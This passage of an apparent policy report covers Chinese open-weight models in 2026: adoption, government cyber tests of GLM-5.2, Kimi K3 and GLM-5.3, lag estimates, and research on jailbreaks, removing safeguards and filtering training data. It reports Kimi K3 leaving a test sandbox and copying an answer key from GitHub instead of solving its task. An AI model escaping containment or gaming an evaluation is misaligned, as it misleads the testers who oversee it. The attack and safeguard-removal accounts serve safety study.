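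Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in the August 2026 ranking had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek took first place by weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had held it for 51 weeks. The investment research firm Sacra estimated in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the use of Chinese models on the service grew sevenfold between March and August.

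Qwen is much less prominent on OpenRouter than in the download figures. In July 2026, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Chinese companies had made all of OpenRouter's top six models, and named Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai but not Alibaba, Qwen's developer. This is probably because people run small Qwen models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them, and pay a host for models that are too big to run at home. Downloads and OpenRouter rankings therefore measure different kinds of use, and Chinese companies lead in both.

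OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, however. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put it at 1 to 2% of the world's token use in February 2026 and noted that it leans towards open models by design. Its customers are mostly developers who compare prices and switch easily. The ranking doesn't include a law firm that buys Claude directly from Anthropic, or someone using ChatGPT or a Qwen app in China. Seven places in the top ten therefore show what price-conscious developers choose when every model is available to them, but they don't amount to 70% of the world's AI use.

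Estimates for the whole market are much lower and not very consistent. When Mozilla announced the first edition of its study, it said that open models handled roughly a third of real-world AI use. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same study but puts the share at 20%, measured by tokens. Both put open models' share of revenue at 4%. These figures include American and European open models, so the Chinese share must be lower. On Vercel, an American platform for building websites and apps, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙.

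### Who uses Chinese models, and why

There is little data by region. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers, of whom 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. According to UC Today, 89% of developers in Greater China and East Asia used open models, compared with 70% in Western Europe. Western Europe and South America were the only regions where more developers used closed models than open ones. But the survey covered open models in general, so a developer who uses only models from the French company Mistral counts the same as one who uses Qwen.

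The evidence on researchers' use is better. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models appear in research papers. Among papers that used only one family of models, 22% used Qwen, which made up half of all open-weight choices. Chinese families together made up 60.5% of open-weight choices. Much academic work on how language models behave is therefore work on Chinese models, which helps anyone trying to understand those models. It also means that a government that restricted them would face early objections from its own universities.

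American businesses have adopted them too. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes companies beginning to look beyond American suppliers as the performance gap closes. The best-known product is Composer, the American company Cursor's coding model, which Interconnects described as a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model. In March 2026, after a user spotted the name in a technical identifier, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It said that about three quarters of the computing behind the finished model had gone into its own further training. The "AI bill of materials" that two House committees proposed in November would have disclosed the Chinese base to Cursor's customers, who had been using it without knowing.

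Price is a major reason for such choices. 凤凰网 reports list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The saving on a finished job can be smaller because models differ in how many tokens they need. On a software engineering test where GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 solved almost the same share of tasks, GLM-5.3 still cost much less, averaging $3.99 per task compared with $13.41 for Fable 5.

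Many companies now send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, a practice called model routing. They keep expensive closed models for difficult reasoning and use cheap ones, often Chinese, for the rest. 龙 cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS that found about 60% of firms had limited their AI spending in some way. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says technology companies also choose open models because they don't want their core products to depend on systems they can't control. Hugging Face benefits when people hold this view, but Cursor's decision to train its own model on an open base suggests that others share it.

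The price advantage may not last. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August 2026, making output tokens 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive. Mozilla calls this the first such increase for an open model. Running these models is also harder than downloading them. In Mozilla's survey, open models were used in live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers most often complained about the cost of infrastructure.

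### If Alibaba stopped publishing

Alibaba already publishes the weights of only some Qwen models. The closed Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Stan. Eighteen days after launching it, Alibaba released the weights of the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B for free. This makes commercial sense because if Alibaba published Qwen4-Max, hardly anyone could run it at home, but other cloud companies could host it and take Alibaba's customers. The small model attracts developers, some of whom will later pay for the large one.

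If Alibaba went further and stopped publishing models altogether, existing users would notice very little at first, because Alibaba can't revoke the Apache 2.0 licence on models already released under it. AI Singapore could keep improving its Qwen-based Sea-Lion for years.

Old weights remain in use for a long time. Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024, and AI World counted more than 500 million downloads of them in 2025. In *ABLE*'s June 2026 table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in September 2024, has 6.4 million downloads, while the newer Qwen3-8B has 4.4 million. Developers who have a working product seldom replace its model just because a better one exists, and many university courses and tutorials still name older models. *The ATOM Report* found that Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of derivatives even though Meta and Google had released few new models.

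How quickly the weights lose their value depends on the task. A model that sorts invoices can keep doing so for as long as the task exists, but a coding agent has to compete with newer ones. The best open models have recently taken only two to five months to match the scores of closed models, according to 凤凰网. At that pace, a base model with no successor would look weak within a year. It also wouldn't know about new programming tools or recent events unless someone trained it further, and nobody at Alibaba would fix its flaws.

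Users would then have to find another base, and the history of Sea-Lion suggests that they can. AI Singapore built earlier versions on Llama and Gemma before it turned to Qwen. Its collection of Southeast Asian text is harder to replace than the base model, and it can use the same text to train another company's model. Customers on OpenRouter can switch even more easily, usually by changing one line of code. Use of DeepSeek there rose quickly and could fall just as quickly.

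Western developers have more to offer such users than they did a year ago. Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection all released notable open models in autumn 2026. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, a record for a Western model, though Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had passed 13,000 in its first month. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has been downloaded 2.44 million times. Users who left Qwen could also switch to DeepSeek or GLM, so overall use of Chinese models would not fall much if one company stopped publishing open models. It would fall substantially only if all the leading Chinese developers stopped, either because they no longer gained from publishing or because Beijing told them to. Even then, the capabilities available to everyone would not fall below the level of the last release.

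## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: what government testers found

The latest published weights set a minimum for what anyone can do with AI, and government testers have tried to measure that minimum for hacking. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, published three assessments of Chinese open-weight models. The agencies placed GLM-5.2 some months behind the best closed models, and found that Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier. Five weeks later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which did far better than either model on one of the main tests.

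### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

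GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. Its results were close to theirs at all four levels of difficulty, so its average wasn't due to easy tasks alone. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps, largely in order. According to TechInformed, the steps start with scouting and attacks on web applications, then move to stealing passwords and spreading between machines, and end with taking data out of the network. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the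 attack. It gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best even at its release.

AISI's headline figure, a lag of 4 to 7 months, fits GLM-5.2 well but is too low for V4-Pro, whose lag on the network test must be more than 7 months. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

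The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could have run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. These costs are based on list prices from July, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

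AISI cautions that its simulated network has no defenders and that setting off an alarm carries no penalty. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

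GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, before some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Those jumps came in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected security teams. AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match those gains.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI used a different method and reached almost the same result. It downloaded the weights, ran them on cloud servers it controlled, and finished on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai published the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about four months in hacking and six months overall.

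The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, as some of CAISI's scores (in percent) show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attack code) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
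| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Nearly every recent model scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Their scores differ sharply on PortBench, probably in part because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

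CAISI also tried to hijack agents built on GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. A program that searched for new attacks eventually succeeded, but it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with closed American ones. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models CAISI had tested a year earlier. Its refusals were less dependable, and it never declined to write attack code for ExploitBench.

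### The joint test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot began selling access to the model.

One of their two main tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. The test's 16 checkpoints start with reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and end with arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any instructions.

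Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about five of the 16 checkpoints on average, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. Most of what Kimi K3 wrote would therefore have crashed a program or exposed part of its memory without giving an attacker control of the program.

GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4% on the same test in CAISI's own report. Test set-up can evidently shift a score by two or three points, a sizeable part of Kimi K3's eight-point lead.

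Kimi K3 had a clearer advantage over GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models already on public sale had done this, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, but on a real network each failure might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given initial access.

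The testers ran the American models with their service-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects those models' full ability. A customer who asked the public versions to do the same work would run into filters. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the difference in what an ordinary customer could get from the models was smaller than the scores suggest, and may even have favoured Kimi K3.

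Two weeks later, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left an AISI sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that a configuration flaw in the sandbox left a route to the internet. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 went online and copied the answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub instead of solving its task. It did not attack anyone, unlike the American models that had broken into outside systems earlier that summer.

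Frontier Security's chief executive said that the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The escape is poor evidence of hacking skill, since using an open connection and copying an answer takes little of it. It is better evidence that test scores can mislead, because a model that finds the answer key looks more capable than it is. Testers therefore have to read the records of each run as well as the final score.

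### Results four days before the weights

The joint results for Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. Governments had not managed to publish results for GLM-5.2 before its weights were released. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, when a bad result could only warn defenders.

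The Kimi K3 test shows that foreign governments can examine a Chinese model while only its developer has the weights, as long as the developer sells access first. But because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their usual evaluations, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the model as Moonshot had trained it, while people with the weights can train it further.

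The results also had no legal effect in China, and four days would have given Moonshot little time to fix a serious problem. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was voluntary. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but has reportedly left out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A government with the power to block Kimi K3 would still have needed to decide in advance which test result counts as failure. The model would have been allowed under a rule that blocks only models matching the best closed ones, but not under a rule that blocks any model able to take over a simulated company network unaided, because it did so in a single run.

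### GLM-5.3 and the trouble with test settings

The finding that open-weight models could not write the most serious kind of attack code was soon out of date. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 2 October that this ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had by then been public for five weeks. The institute published new results on 30 October, described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 passed an average of 8.34 of the 16 checkpoints, compared with 5.22 for the closed Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks.

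The institute nearly missed this. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, far below its predecessor. The records showed that the model had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings, which mainly affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. An error in the test software can make a model appear to be a year behind, and attackers can keep adjusting their own software until it works.

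Other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI measured about 9.8 checkpoints for the model, though it counted the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute allowed only one. In July, CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, or about 9.2 checkpoints. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, also compared the two models' ability to build complete attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results were similar. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

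ExploitBench still doesn't fully reproduce a real attack. The Japanese testers ran V8 by itself, while a real browser has further protections around it that an attacker must also defeat. The flaws were also publicly known, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included explanations of some of them.

### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is *D* − *T*, where *D* is the model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

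After release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Some published estimates give the lag at release, while others give it on the day of writing. These figures can easily differ by a month or two.

The lag also doesn't measure how much better the best closed models are, and the difference can be large even at three months if closed models are improving quickly. yaroslavvb gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 matched it, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

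The choice of test matters at least as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. New models all score near the maximum on an old test, so the lag seems to vanish, while old models all score near zero on a new test, so their ranking is mostly chance.

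CAISI handles this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that models can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The estimates are uncertain when a model has taken few tests, as with Kimi K3.

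### The newest estimates and why they differ

GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the research institute Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March with 157 and GPT-5.5 from April with 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

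The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months it estimated in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, suggested that the gap was narrowing.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on a general index of model ability. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although it was released only two days earlier. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights, the best open-weight models would therefore fall back by about three months on this index.

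| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag at release | Lag later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 months | |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 months | |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 to 6 months (calculated from their dates) | 6 to 7 months in October |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days | |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | 93 days on 3 December |
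| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days | 177 days on 3 December |

Much of the difference between Epoch's figure of six to seven months and Raschka's 93 days comes from the dates they used. Epoch counted back from October, about two months after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. Counted from the release of its weights, GLM-5.3's lag was roughly four to six months, close to what AISI had found for GLM-5.2.

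The rest comes mainly from what the two indexes measure. Hacking ability and general ability don't necessarily advance together, especially in Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot cut hacking data from that model before publishing it. Its short general lag is therefore weak evidence of how soon attackers will get the skills of the best closed models. Some Chinese developers may also have shortened their lag by distilling the closed models they are compared with.

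Standard test scores may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones at everyday work. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those.

All these figures also depend on the date from which a closed model is counted. Raschka includes only models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before Fable 5.1's release, Moonshot was about four months behind on 4 November rather than two. Outsiders seldom know when a laboratory first reached a score in private, so a lag measured from public releases is a minimum estimate of the gap between laboratories.

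Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let trusted defenders use it to look for flaws in important software. They found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues. A count that starts with public release leaves out the time when these defenders were already using the model. They had between four and five months from the announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

### Who can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

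Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, change and pass on the weights, according to TechInformed. Larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use, so both companies and criminals can run Kimi K3 privately without a separate agreement.

Hardware is a much greater obstacle. For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights should fit in the fast memory of graphics chips (GPUs). The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and its newer B300 has 288.

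| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 10 |
| About 4.5, as published | 1.56 terabytes | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.7 terabytes | 5 | 3 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Data centres usually install such chips in servers of eight. One B300 server can hold Kimi K3 as published, with about 700 gigabytes to spare, while H200s would take two servers. Shrinking the weights to two bits would save a good deal of money but usually makes the model noticeably less accurate. Retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory as running them, though some fine-tuning methods need less memory because they train only a small addition.

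A B300 server costs several hundred thousand dollars, but renting one for a short job is much cheaper. At an assumed $3 to $6 an hour per chip, eight chips cost $24 to $48 an hour, or roughly $600 to $1,200 a day. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a research group, a medium-sized company or a ransomware gang could.

A hosted copy makes more sense for ordinary users because the host splits the cost of a server among many customers. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on GLM-5.2, a smaller model than Kimi K3, would cost $46, which would rent a private eight-chip server for only an hour or two. People who self-host Kimi K3 pay much more in exchange for privacy and freedom from a host's filters.

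An attacker can also pick a smaller model, and GLM-5.3 is much smaller than Kimi K3 and better at writing attack code. Z.ai published it a month after Kimi K3's weights came out. Its most compressed version needs about 217 gigabytes, which fits on a single B300, although that much compression probably makes it less capable. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on Firefox in Epoch's experiments for about $1,000 of computing.

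Models that run on a laptop take longer to catch up. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters. Less than seven months later, OpenAI published gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 117 billion. In tests by CAISI, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, while R1 solved 16.7%. On GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, gpt-oss scored slightly lower than R1, 71.2% to 72.6%. Small models appear to gain practical skills faster than knowledge, perhaps because they have less room to store facts.

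Qwen4-35B-A3B, which fits on a good laptop, is 80 times smaller than Kimi K3. If models kept shrinking at the pace seen between R1 and gpt-oss, a laptop model would match Kimi K3's hacking ability about 16 months after Kimi K3's release, towards the end of 2027. This is a guess based on a single pair of models, and the wait may well be shorter, since gpt-oss already scored far higher than R1 on hacking when it was released.

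## Tests of safeguards in published models

GLM-5.3 can write working attack code, and its safeguards determine whether it will do so for anyone who asks. The safeguards trained into published weights, mainly training to refuse harmful requests, can fail in two ways. If the developer does this training poorly, the model helps with dangerous work from the day of release. Even if the developer does it well, someone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Better training can fix the first problem, but researchers have found only partial remedies for the second.

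### Models that refused little from the start

The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model works on attack code for up to 300 turns.

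The two sets of results are compatible. GLM-5.2 appears to respond more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work itself, so it refuses a user who admits to a crime but helps with similar work presented as a technical task. Developers would find this hard to avoid, because defenders also write attack code to prove that a flaw is real. Refusing all such requests also causes problems, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July.

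CAISI tested the biology safeguards with a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would count against the safeguards, so these results don't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

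CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a self-hosting user would, but tested the American models as their developers sell them, with service-level safeguards switched on. The results fairly reflect what the two kinds of user would get, but they can't show how much of the gap between the models comes from better refusal training and how much from the filters.

Moonshot's models have a similar record. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that the model, which Moonshot had released without a safety evaluation, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in fields relevant to weapons, but refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Forkast quotes a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI as finding that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks "without pushback".

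Z.ai promised more safeguards for GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch. Only the training comes with the weights. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison is again between a downloadable model and a protected service, in this case the testers' own. Even so, a failure rate of at least 64% is poor for a model whose developer had delayed its release to strengthen its safety.

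The safeguards in closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that work for many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can then patch their models for every user, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do for copies already downloaded.

### Refusals that users remove later

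Even good refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals. Developers teach refusal late in training, through fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes other researchers' 2023 explanation that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds only a thin "wrapper."

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200. This is one figure for one model, though it comes from someone who usually argues in favour of running models at home. A typical user would pay less, because one person can modify the model and upload it for everyone else. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately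 removed. Some people use these versions for lawful purposes, such as analysing malware, but anyone can download them.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much more dangerous ability a model has without its safeguards than with them. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biology, chemistry and hacking. The gap widened as the models got larger. Very small models have little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so removing the safeguards from a flagship model does more harm than removing them from one small enough to run on a phone.

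CAISI did not test altered versions of GLM-5.2. It describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because they cover only what people can obtain by rewording their requests.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning made models less safe, and adds that standard tests often miss the change. This matters for Qwen because so many people adapt its models. A bank that fine-tunes a Qwen model on customer letters may make it less safe than the original without ever finding out. For everyday products, such accidents may well be a bigger problem than deliberate removal of safeguards.

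Refusal training is still worth having. Most people use a model without modifying it, often through a hosting service, and a refusal will stop many who ask on impulse. A rule requiring strong refusals would make chatbots safer for the public, but it would do very little against a criminal group with $1,200 to spend.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Removing a model's refusals can't reveal information the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions from which they had filtered out material related to biological threats.

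The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8.4% of the main training set. A small language model trained to recognise the risky material could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. In a gentler version, they used the second stage for the final phase of training and removed about 5% of the documents there instead of 9.4%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

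The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models had little of this knowledge but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier protections.

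This is the strongest result so far for a defence that survives publication. It shows that relearning is difficult but does not rule it out. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training text. A well-funded group could collect more and train for longer, though it would need people who know which text to collect.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. This limitation has become more important as people use models as agents that read web pages and documents.

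The models in the study were also small and not trained to hold a conversation. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, where guessing would give 25%, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to remove. A model a hundred times larger might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data. In a later talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, one of the researchers nonetheless argued that existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights.

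Companies have begun to filter training data too. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, its August 2025 open-weight model. In November 2026, Moonshot removed hacking data from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because much of what a model learns in order to repair code also helps it break code. A company could also remove most of virology without annoying many customers, but many of them pay for programming. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so its results don't show how much fine-tuning Moonshot's filtering would withstand.

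### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge in a model but train the model to make that knowledge hard for attackers to reach. In circuit breaking, they retrain the model so that its internal signals become scrambled when it deals with a dangerous subject. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's internal signals to push it towards harmful answers, and train it to resist.

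Existing tamper-resistance methods work reasonably well against cleverly worded prompts but poorly against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, often far fewer. The researchers left out one well-known method because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had also found that it damaged the model's fluency and other abilities and still resisted retraining poorly.

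Circuit breaking helped when the prompt contained dangerous information, a case where filtering fails. A model with both protections was therefore harder to misuse than a model with only one. But no defence or combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

Attackers can work on published model files for years and use methods invented after release. Laboratory results on tamper resistance cover only the attacks tested, so they should count for less in a decision to publish a model than similar results would for a hosted model.

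### Testing a deliberately altered version

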